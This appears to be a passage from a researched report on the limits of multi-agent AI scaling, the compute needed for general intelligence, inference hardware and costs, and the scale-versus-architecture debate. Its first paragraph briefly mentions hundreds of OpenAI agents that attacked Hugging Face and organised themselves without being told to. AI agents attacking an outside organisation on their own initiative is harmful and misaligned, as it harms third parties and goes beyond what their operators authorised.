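A coordinating agent often splits the task into parts and merges the results. For a financial report, one agent might analyse sales, another costs and a third the market. Other systems assign roles, so that one agent plans, another carries out the work and a third criticizes the result. Newer models can also organize themselves. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 formed teams and divided up the work without being told to.

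Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 mathematics problems, and they could share findings through a public bulletin board, private messages and a library of successful solutions (Import AI, 2026). A group of agents must also choose among its results, by a vote, a judging agent or an outside check such as a test suite. This choice is as hard as picking the right answer from repeated samples.

Communication gets expensive as a group grows. Suppose K agents work for T rounds, and before each new round every agent reads the latest message from every other agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many independent answers a single agent could produce with the same number of tokens:

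$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

Here r is the answer's share of the total tokens in one prompt and its answer. If r is one half, five agents working for two rounds use as many tokens as 20 independent answers. A hundred agents use the same number as 5,150 independent answers, and about 96% of those tokens are used to read messages. A large group therefore has to limit who reads what, for instance by splitting into smaller groups or circulating summaries.

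### Amdahl's law

Some parts of a task have to wait for others. If a share s of the work must happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among N agents, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up:

$$\frac{1}{s + \dfrac{1-s}{N}}$$

Suppose a task takes one agent 100 hours, and 10% of the work is serial. Ten agents need 10 hours for the serial part and 9 hours for the rest, or 19 hours. A hundred agents need 10.9 hours, and 10,000 need 10 hours and about half a minute. No number of agents can finish in less than 10 hours, so the speed-up can't exceed tenfold.

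Some of this waiting comes from inherently serial problems, and some comes from the outside world. For example, a researcher can't analyse an experiment before it ends. Work can also wait on people. Dr. Web's *Parallele KI-Agenten* reports an argument by Addy Osmani, a developer at Google, that extra coding agents only lengthen the queue of work waiting for a human reviewer.

Amdahl's law can overestimate how much faster a group will finish a fixed task, because it ignores duplicated work and communication overhead. But it doesn't account for a group's ability to explore more approaches than one agent would have time for. Proof search is well suited to this, since different agents can try different routes and only one has to succeed.

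### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether these equations allow a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly to speed up without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they do, in a version of the problem where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

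OpenAI started on 1 September with agents running an unreleased model. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours.

OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had roughly 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

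Multiplying 10,000 agents by 88 hours gives a rough figure of 100 agent-years, because many agents joined during the run. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or 48,000 tokens per message, so most of the output was probably the agents' own working rather than messages. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

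Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and verifying it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the prize problem. In September, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute hadn't accepted it. The mathematics magazine Plus also described mathematicians as still checking the result that month. Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, treated the matter as settled.

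Even if the proof is right, it doesn't show that the problem needed 10,000 agents. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, discussed the run in an interview with Patel (2026, *Noam Brown*). According to Understanding AI, he said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive. He gave most of the credit to the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

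Running 1,000 agents for 88 hours would show whether a tenth of the compute was enough. Running them for 37 days would take about as much compute as the original run and show whether running more agents at once mattered for anything except speed. Speed alone mattered a lot here, because a single agent would have needed about a century to do the same amount of work.

### Teams against single agents with equal compute

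Smaller experiments do compare teams of agents with single agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites one of the best-known results in favour of teams, in which Anthropic's multi-agent research system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Because a team normally uses more tokens, we can't tell how much of that gain came from teamwork and how much from extra compute.

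Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine studies to see how much the measured advantage of agent teams depends on what they are compared with. In 123 cases, a team beat a single answer from one agent, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the team was compared with several independent answers. Against baselines that used repeated sampling or a similar compute budget, the teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate.

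One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, covered 14 combinations of models and benchmarks. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A vote on five agents' first answers, before they had read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time. After the agents debated, they were right only 71.5% of the time, even though the debate used more compute than the vote. Like a single model's revisions, a debate can change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

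The same pattern appears when the agents reason for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams equal budgets of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that they tested four models and five team designs, and that the single agent was almost always best or tied for best. Tran and Kiela argue that every handoff between agents risks losing information, while a single agent keeps everything in one chain of reasoning.

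Assigning roles didn't help much either. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. With the same number of model calls, the team scored 1.5 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the team got two to three times as much compute as the single agent, each succeeded on 73.9% of tasks.

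### When several agents beat one

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on whether the task splits into independent parts. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents and teams across models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments with the same prompts, tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, which does split this way, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every team design did 39% to 70% worse, because each action changes the inventory that later actions depend on.

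Teams also helped less as the single agent got better. When the single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents usually helped little or made results worse. This threshold is a rule of thumb for the systems in the study. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also considers the compute budgets only approximately matched, because the experiments capped the number of steps.

A team can also help when one agent can't use all the information itself. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, teams did better than single agents when the input text was badly corrupted, because splitting up the work helped filter out the noise. Weaker models also benefited more from teamwork. A team could have a similar advantage when there is too much evidence to fit into one agent's input, but these experiments didn't test that.

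Agents need to communicate if each holds different evidence. For example, if three agents each see one coin and must say whether the number of heads is odd, they need to combine all three observations, because one or two coins give no information about the answer. If every agent has the same input, messages can't add information about the answer. Sharing the results of a long calculation can still help, but a single agent could have done that calculation with the same compute.

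Agents may fail to combine their evidence even when a task requires it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an open model on a task that split the clues between agents. Debating agents did better than agents that used less compute and didn't communicate, but worse than random guessing among the four options and worse than a control in which the messages had mismatched content.

Most of these systems relied on prompts to make agents cooperate. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, and Brown says that earlier reasoning models worked badly in groups because they had learned to think alone. Newer models may therefore work together better than results from the earlier ones suggest.

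The best evidence that teams of agents can do more than save time comes from a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, though it covers only a few examples. Understanding AI reports that teams scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and that only a team finished one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way.

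### From ten agents to a hundred

A much larger team of agents may add little to what a small one can do. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to 10. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mainly helped finish these tasks faster.

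A large group can also do worse than a smaller one. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* describes a game used by researchers at NTT Research and Harvard. Each agent sees part of a national flag, and the agents discuss which country it belongs to until at least 85% agree for three rounds or they run out of steps. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. The best group size would probably differ for another task or another way of sharing messages.

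Economists describe diminishing returns of this kind with a number called λ. If N researchers work at once, their combined rate of progress is proportional to

$$N^\lambda$$

When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but when λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. Understanding AI reports that Toby Ord estimates λ to be between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, similar to economists' estimates for people. At those values, a hundred agents would work about 10 to 25 times as fast as one, but would use 4 to 10 times as much compute to reach the same result.

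### What would a billion AI researchers add?

The value of λ matters most in forecasts of AI systems that improve AI. If a data centre could run millions of AI researchers, their number might offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress could keep accelerating.

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that existing experiments don't support this. He distinguishes power-law returns, like those in the formula above, from logarithmic returns, in which each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. If that amount is 5 points on a test, 100 agents score 10 points more than one, and a billion agents score only 45 points more. Naam concludes that the clearest evidence from larger teams shows logarithmic or even flatter gains on hard problems. He acknowledges that the data is more limited than he would like and that better methods of cooperation could change this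 conclusion.

He also cites OpenAI figures that he says show its researchers using 124 times as many tokens each but running only 1.6 times as many experiments. If this followed a power law, the exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the tokens would add only 7% more experiments. But tokens per researcher don't measure how many agents worked together, and experiments also need chips and time to run. The extra tokens may also have made the experiments better. The figures are therefore weak evidence about how well groups of agents solve hard problems.

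The forecasting models that Naam disputes assume much higher returns to added research labour. In an illustrative model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling the effective amount of research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, if the current level of the software is held fixed. Both assumptions concern research output, and Naam's account gives no measurements of AI teams to support them.

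The last column below shows what each figure would imply if the same power law held for a 100-fold increase:

| | What increases | What it affects | Effect of doubling | Effect of a 100-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (assumption) | Effective research labour | Rate of software improvement | 2.6 times | About 570 times |
| Davidson and Eth (assumption) | Researchers | Papers | 2 times | 100 times |
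| Ord (estimate) | GPT-5.6 Sol agents | Speed of work | 1.4–1.6 times | 10–25 times |
| OpenAI's figures, according to Naam | Tokens per researcher | Experiments per researcher | 1.07 times | 1.6 times |

The rows measure different things, so they can't all estimate the same λ. Naam mainly asks whether more agents can solve harder problems, while the forecasting models estimate how much research a larger workforce produces. Both could be partly right, since a hundred agents might finish many manageable projects sooner without being able to solve a problem that defeats ten. Naam accepts that more agents speed up work, but he expects self-sustaining progress to require conceptual breakthroughs. If many small improvements are enough, his evidence matters much less.

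Even the forecasting models may overestimate how many researchers can work at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a forecast needs to include both how quickly technology produces research effort and how quickly it improves our ability to use large amounts of that effort at once.

In AI research, experiments are an obvious limit. In the interview summarized in Chinese in 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, Brown contrasts mathematics, where progress depends almost entirely on thinking, with machine learning, where researchers have to train models and wait for the results. He considers even a threefold speedup enormous, though he doesn't rule out a tenfold one. By Amdahl's law, if experiments that must run one after another take up a third of a research project's time, even a billion agents could make it at most three times as fast.

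## How much compute would a general system need while it works, and how fast?

A system that has to solve unfamiliar problems can't do all its computing in advance. Nobody has built a system that everyone agrees is general, so nobody can measure how much compute one needs during a task. But the human brain can do all the tasks in question, so estimates of the brain's computation give a rough idea of how much compute would be enough.

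### What the brain suggests

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of expressing the brain's abilities in FLOPs per second.

Carlsmith puts most weight on counting the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs to calculate the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second. One FLOP is enough if a signal only adds to a running total in the receiving neuron, and the higher figure allows for more complicated effects. He thinks the same range plausibly covers learning, and that the brain's other forms of signalling add little because most are slower, rarer or less precise.

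The range is wide partly because neuroscientists can't reliably measure what a neuron computes in a living, behaving animal. One very detailed model of a single neuron would imply about 10^21 FLOPs per second for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so a computer might not need to model each one, and fewer than 10^13 FLOPs per second could be enough.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's compute by scaling up from vision. A small network can classify an image with about 10^9 FLOPs, and people can recognize about ten images a second. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOPs per second, but he calls some of the numbers he used "very made-up".

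Another method starts from the brain's power use of about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so an ideal computer using that much power could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOPs per second. Matching the brain could take more than this, because the brain may not work in steps that resemble FLOPs.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOPs per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required below 10%. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which gives a number that is enough but not the minimum. We therefore can't conclude from the brain that general intelligence *requires* 10^15 FLOPs per second.

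Later work hasn't narrowed the range much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives 10^15 to 10^17 and says the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer". *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises Carlsmith's figure to about 3 × 10^16 because the brain is efficient. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain's computation is a good upper bound, and mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that a machine could match people with extremely little compute.

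### From FLOPs to tokens

At the usual two FLOPs per parameter, which *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) also assumes, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOPs to write one. With Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOPs per second, it could write

$$\frac{10^{15}}{2\times 10^{11}} = 5{,}000 \text{ tokens per second}$$

or about 3,750 words. At the ends of his range, the model would write 50 or 500,000 tokens per second.

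By this measure, today's systems use little compute. Inkling 2 Mini uses 152,000 tokens per benchmark task, which takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOPs, or about 1.6 seconds of compute at 10^15 FLOPs per second.

OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem produced about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size. If it has 100 billion active parameters, writing those tokens would have taken about as many FLOPs as a human brain performs in ten months, using the estimate of 10^15 FLOPs per second for the brain. If it has a trillion, the equivalent would be about eight years. These figures leave out the compute for reading the input and for attention over long texts, so the true totals are higher.

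### Why the arithmetic units sit idle

Many data-centre chips can do around 10^15 FLOPs per second, but a large model on such a chip doesn't generate 5,000 tokens per second for one user, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

Suppose a chip can do 10^15 FLOPs per second and read 4 trillion bytes per second from memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters has 100 billion bytes of weights. If the chip has to read them all for every token, it can generate only 40 tokens per second, using less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem, in which the chip loads each weight, uses it once, and then has to load it again for the next token.

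Serving many users together makes better use of the chip. If the chip writes one token for each of 125 users every time it reads the weights, it produces 5,000 tokens per second in total, but each user still gets only 40. The chip also has to store and reread a separate record of each user's text. For long texts, this record can be as large as the weights, which limits how much serving users together helps.

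Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the trade-off between speed for each user and cost per token. In one example, a provider runs a model with 70 billion parameters at 70 tokens per second while using 15% of the hardware's capacity. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) says today's chips are poorly suited to generating text one token at a time, and recommends prioritizing better memory and faster connections over more arithmetic capacity.

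Some newer chips keep the weights in fast memory on the chip itself. Cerebras does this by making one chip as large as a silicon wafer (*Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, 2026). *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), the company's own announcement, says that GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5.

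Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX is faster still when running a smaller model. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, with 100,000 tokens of input. The next-fastest service reached 870, but it was serving many customers, while Nvidia's system handled one request at a time.

At this speed, even more arithmetic capacity sits idle. Each LPX chip holds only about 500 megabytes, so the model needs roughly 62 chips just to store its weights. By the two-FLOP rule, writing 3,431 tokens per second uses about 0.3% of those chips' arithmetic capacity. Even with the weights in fast memory, each token has to pass through the layers in order, and the chips have to exchange results as it does. A token takes about 290 microseconds and a message between chips takes 0.35 microseconds, so a few hundred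 messages in a row would use up much of that time.

### When the world doesn't wait

In most tests of AI agents, the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games that keep running while the model reasons. The model crosses a busy road in one, steers a growing snake towards apples in another, and cooks with a partner in the third. If it hasn't chosen an action by the next step, the game uses a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

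Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens so that their results wouldn't depend on hardware. Their tightest deadline was 4,000 tokens per step, which takes almost a minute to generate at 70 tokens per second but just over a second at the LPX's speed. Whether a model can meet a deadline therefore depends on its hardware as well as on how much it reasons.

Researchers compared two game-playing agents, one that chose quickly at every step and one that planned for as long as it needed, and scored each from 0 to 1. As the games got harder, the quick agent's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15. The planner scored 0.92 with the loosest deadline but 0.05 with the tightest. In one game of Snake, the quick agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself. The planner detected the trap, but the snake had moved by the time the plan was ready, and the plan steered the snake into a wall.

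Wen and colleagues then ran a fast and a slow model in parallel, in a system they call AgileThinker. The slow model plans without interruption. Towards the end of each step, the fast model uses the current state of the game and the slow model's unfinished reasoning to choose a move. This works because different information goes out of date at different rates. "That apple is a trap" may stay true for many steps, while the snake's position changes at every step. The pair scored 0.50 on the hardest games and 0.58 with the tightest deadline.

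Simply cutting the planner off at the deadline worked badly, because it usually hadn't reached an action yet. A model can learn to manage its time better, however. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a single model with 4 billion parameters on Snake and a road-crossing game, then tested it with deadlines of 50 to 400 tokens per step. The table shows its scores on the kinds of Snake task it had practised, with each row adding one change to the training:

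| Training | 200 tokens per step | 50 tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| The game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| The model sees changes while it thinks | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Deadlines tighten gradually during training | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The fully trained model also beat AgileThinker, but Schneider and colleagues built their AgileThinker pair from a small model that had trained only in games that wait for each move. A pair of larger models trained under time pressure might do better.

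These two games are simple, but they show that a tight deadline doesn't always require much compute. This model uses about 4 × 10^11 FLOPs to generate fifty tokens. If the game moved ten times a second, the model would need 4 × 10^12 FLOPs per second, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. It would also have to generate 500 tokens per second in sequence, which is much harder to achieve than that rate of arithmetic.

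### Which waits more chips can shorten

More chips shorten the queue when many people use a service at once. They can also help a model read a long document faster, because it processes input tokens in parallel.

When a model writes, each token depends on the ones before it. A provider can split the work of each layer among several chips, but beyond some point, sending data between the chips adds more time than splitting the arithmetic saves. After that, a single chain of thought gets faster only with faster connections, fewer layers or fewer tokens.

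Neither kind of improvement shortens the time an agent spends waiting for something outside the model. Suppose a coding agent writes for six minutes and waits four minutes for tests to run. If it writes ten times faster, the job takes 4.6 minutes instead of ten, and no increase in writing speed can cut it below four. NVIDIA (2026) says the LPX lets agents do tasks such as coding in "minutes versus hours", which could be true only if writing takes up nearly all of the time spent on the task.

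### What a task costs now

The cost of a task varies widely. Inkling's benchmark tasks cost $0.59 on average, while the tokens for the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost about $6.5 million at public prices. An agent's cost also depends on much more than the number of tokens it writes.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open model. At low reasoning effort, the shares were:

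| | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Input the service has already processed | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

The agent sends its whole record back to the model at every turn, so most of the tokens are repeats. The service stores its earlier computation on these tokens and charges much less to reuse it. At these prices, an output token costs about 50 times as much as a repeated input token, so two tasks with the same number of tokens can differ greatly in cost.

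Clearer instructions can sometimes replace extra reasoning. On one of the five coding tasks in the same experiment, the agent succeeded 47% of the time at low effort with only the original bug report. More reasoning raised this to 99%, but so did a better-structured description of the task.

Agents are still cheap compared with people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. If a person would take 12 hours at $100 an hour, the task would cost $1,200 with a person and about $36 with an agent. Even if the agent fails half the time and needs two attempts, the total is about $72, which is still far less than the person would cost, provided that checking the results is cheap.

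### Are tasks getting cheaper?

Once a model can do a task, the cost of doing it tends to fall sharply. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for that score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by only about a factor of three in those eight months. Epoch very roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

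Epoch AI earlier estimated that the price of using a language model at a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Epoch now considers that analysis poor evidence for this question, because it didn't account for reasoning models and developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also found that how fast prices fall depends on the level of performance. Prices fell by a factor of almost 32 a year for the more capable models but only about 1.7 for the least capable. The best available performance kept getting more expensive, and on some benchmarks a significant part of the apparent progress came from using more expensive models.

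The price of the best available result can rise every year even as the price of any given result falls. For example, if the best result costs $100 this year, the same result might cost $10 next year, while a new and better result costs $200.

Neither trend shows how the cost of ordinary tasks changes when models write more tokens for each one. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to measure this with an index that multiplies each model's price by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. The results don't show whether the cost per task rose or fell, so they aren't evidence that it has stopped falling. All the token counts came from July or August 2026, and the index relies on the assumption that each model used the same number in earlier months. It also covers only 14 of the 87 models that had offered the lowest cost for their ability.

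Prices can also move differently from compute use. Epoch AI expects that a shortage of chips could raise the price of the best models even while the models become more efficient.

### Does the burden last?

Ord treats longer reasoning as a lasting cost because users pay for it again with every task. Epoch AI agrees that new and harder tasks often need more steps, and that more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more steps into a single forward pass. But it disputes that the cost persists. If a complex job costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it, a tenfold fall each year would bring the price to $500 after two years.

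Epoch also doubts Ord's estimate of how poorly reinforcement learning scales. In one experiment that used far less compute than o1, a better training algorithm more than doubled the gain from each increase in training. Ord's curves may therefore describe OpenAI's early methods rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Epoch's argument is stronger for any fixed task, while Ord's is stronger for tasks at the edge of what AI can do. General intelligence, meaning the ability to do what people can do, is closer to a fixed task because human abilities change slowly. A system that first matched them at great expense would therefore probably become much cheaper to run. Smaller models, better training and faster chips would all lower the cost, as would using more compute in training to reduce the amount needed at test time.

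The fall can't go on forever. Epoch suggests that below some size a model may be too small to be a strong general agent, however its developer trains it. It also notes that small models trained on larger ones' answers tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. Nobody knows where the minimum is, but Carlsmith's estimate suggests it isn't large by current standards. A single LPX chip can do about 1.2 × 10^15 simple 8-bit operations per second, so a rack of 256 exceeds the top of his main range.

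Memory may be harder to provide than arithmetic. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that the brain stores about 10^15 bytes, which would fill the memory of roughly 3,500 of Nvidia's latest Rubin chips. That much should be enough for a general system, but it may not be necessary, since current models do a great deal with far less.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of the world's hardware to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models.

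A general system would need enough memory to hold what it knows and enough speed to finish its sequential steps before a deadline. The first such system might also need an enormous amount of compute, because nobody would have had time to make its methods efficient. But there is little evidence that the amount has to stay large, and the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is good evidence that it doesn't.

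## Is the missing ingredient architecture or scale?

Many data-centre chips already do about as much arithmetic per second as Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, so a shortage of compute can't be the only thing holding AI systems back. Some researchers think these systems mainly need more training, while others think they need a different design. Researchers on the same side still propose different changes, and several of these proposals could be right at once.

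### The case for scale

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known argument for scale. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into AI systems, which helps for a while, but methods that use more computation overtake those systems. One of his examples is the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which relied on massive, deep search. Another is speech recognition, where deep learning used less human knowledge and more computation than earlier methods, along with huge training sets.

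People often cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" in support of bigger models, but it is also an argument for test-time compute. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen describes the winning methods as "notably search and learning", and a chess program searches during the game. The essay is also compatible with new architectures. Sutton objects to building in human knowledge, but a new kind of network that used computation better would fit his argument, as the transformer did.

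Leaders of AI companies make a narrower claim about large language models. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Alex Kantrowitz asked Brockman why OpenAI had dropped video generation to concentrate on its GPT models. Brockman answered that there was no longer any doubt about how far text models could go: "it is going to go to AGI". But much of his explanation was about scarce compute. OpenAI builds its video models very differently from its GPT models and didn't have enough compute to develop both, so it now continues the video research only for robotics. The decision shows OpenAI's priorities, but it is weak evidence that video models can't lead to AGI.

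Brockman also thinks that more than training matters. He told Kantrowitz that progress is "no longer just about the model" and that the harness matters too. Companies that defend scaling usually mean keeping the same broad kind of network and improving everything around it.

In a talk at Stanford, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "betting against LLMs scaling at this point feels quite misguided to me". The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports that he pointed to an OpenAI model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture, but admitted that language models "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that need good judgement. The Decoder also reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made similar remarks in favour of scaling.

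### What the sceptics would change

LeCun objects to the use of language models as the route to general intelligence. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before leaving Meta in 2025, as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, down to the position of each leaf on a tree in the wind. JEPA converts its input into an abstract state that leaves out such details, then predicts the next state. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 could move unfamiliar objects on command.

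LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to build a *world model* that predicts the result of each possible action, so that an agent can compare actions before choosing one. LeCun disagrees with OpenAI about what a general system should learn to predict, but his design also involves iteration, since comparing actions is a form of it.

Marcus has long wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic components, which apply explicit rules to variables. A rule for adding two numbers works for any pair, whereas a network that learned addition from examples may fail on numbers longer than those it has seen. Chollet made a related suggestion in 2019, that a system could solve ARC puzzles by searching for a program that turns each example input into its output. A neural network could guide the search towards promising programs.

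*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarizes the view of OpenAI's former chief scientist, who now has his own company, Safe Superintelligence. He divides recent history into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and now another age of research, "just with big computers". His account doesn't identify the missing ingredient, so it is hard to test.

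Sutton has become a critic of language models too. He now emphasizes systems that learn from the results of their own actions instead of from human-written text. This is more consistent with his essay than it may seem, because training on human text is also a way to put human knowledge into a machine.

Altman appears on both sides because of a remark he made in February 2026 at TreeHacks, a student programming event at Stanford. Dubach quotes him in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* as betting that someone will find a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. It was a leading design for language before the transformer.

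Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that scaling won't lead to AGI. But Altman predicted a large gain, which is different from saying that AGI requires it. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), he also said in the same talk that the second-year students would graduate into a world with AGI. He seems to expect both AGI soon and a better architecture.

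The positions differ in which of the four factors they concern and in what would count against them:

| Position | Factor | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton in 2019: use general methods and more computation | Amount of training, test-time procedure | Systems with built-in human knowledge keep their lead as compute grows |
| Brockman, Altman and Amodei: keep scaling language models | Mainly amount of training | On some tasks people can do, scores level off despite more training and test-time compute |
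| LeCun: build world models | Structure, training method | A language model plans reliably in unfamiliar physical situations |
| Marcus: add symbolic components | Structure | A network without them applies rules reliably to cases unlike its training data |
| Chollet: search for programs | Test-time procedure, structure | A system learns unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people without such a search |
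| Sutskever: return to research | Not specified | Current methods reach human generality with more compute alone |
| Sutton now: learn from experience | Training method | A model trained mostly on human text, then frozen, keeps up with people in a new job for months |
| Altman's bet: a better architecture | Structure | Years of well-funded searching find nothing much better than the transformer |

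### What the results of 2026 have changed

The case for scaling language models looks stronger than it did in 2025. The best scores on Epoch's index have kept rising at about the same pace, and models have mastered two ARC benchmarks on which they had scored close to zero. Transformer acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

The new models' scores are evidence against a general plateau, but they don't show that scale alone prevented one, because the new models differ from old ones in more than the amount of training.

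Marcus predicted that scaling wouldn't produce AGI, and he argues that it hasn't. This is weak evidence, since people who expect scaling to succeed later would also expect it not to have succeeded yet. He also cites Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI was "not built right" and Meta's delay of a model. Either could be a problem with one company rather than with scaling.

The programs that Astra wrote to find routes and predict patrols in one of the ARC-AGI-3 games are better evidence for Marcus, because they are symbolic. But nobody had to build a symbolic component into the network, because the model had learned to write code and the harness let it run that code. If this works generally, Marcus could be right that a general system needs symbols but wrong that it needs a new architecture.

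The same games are some evidence that program search isn't strictly required. Astra did nearly as well with its reasoning turned off, as long as the harness managed its memory, and without reasoning it had little opportunity to search explicitly through candidate programs. But Astra could still test its guesses by making moves, and the network may do something like a search internally.

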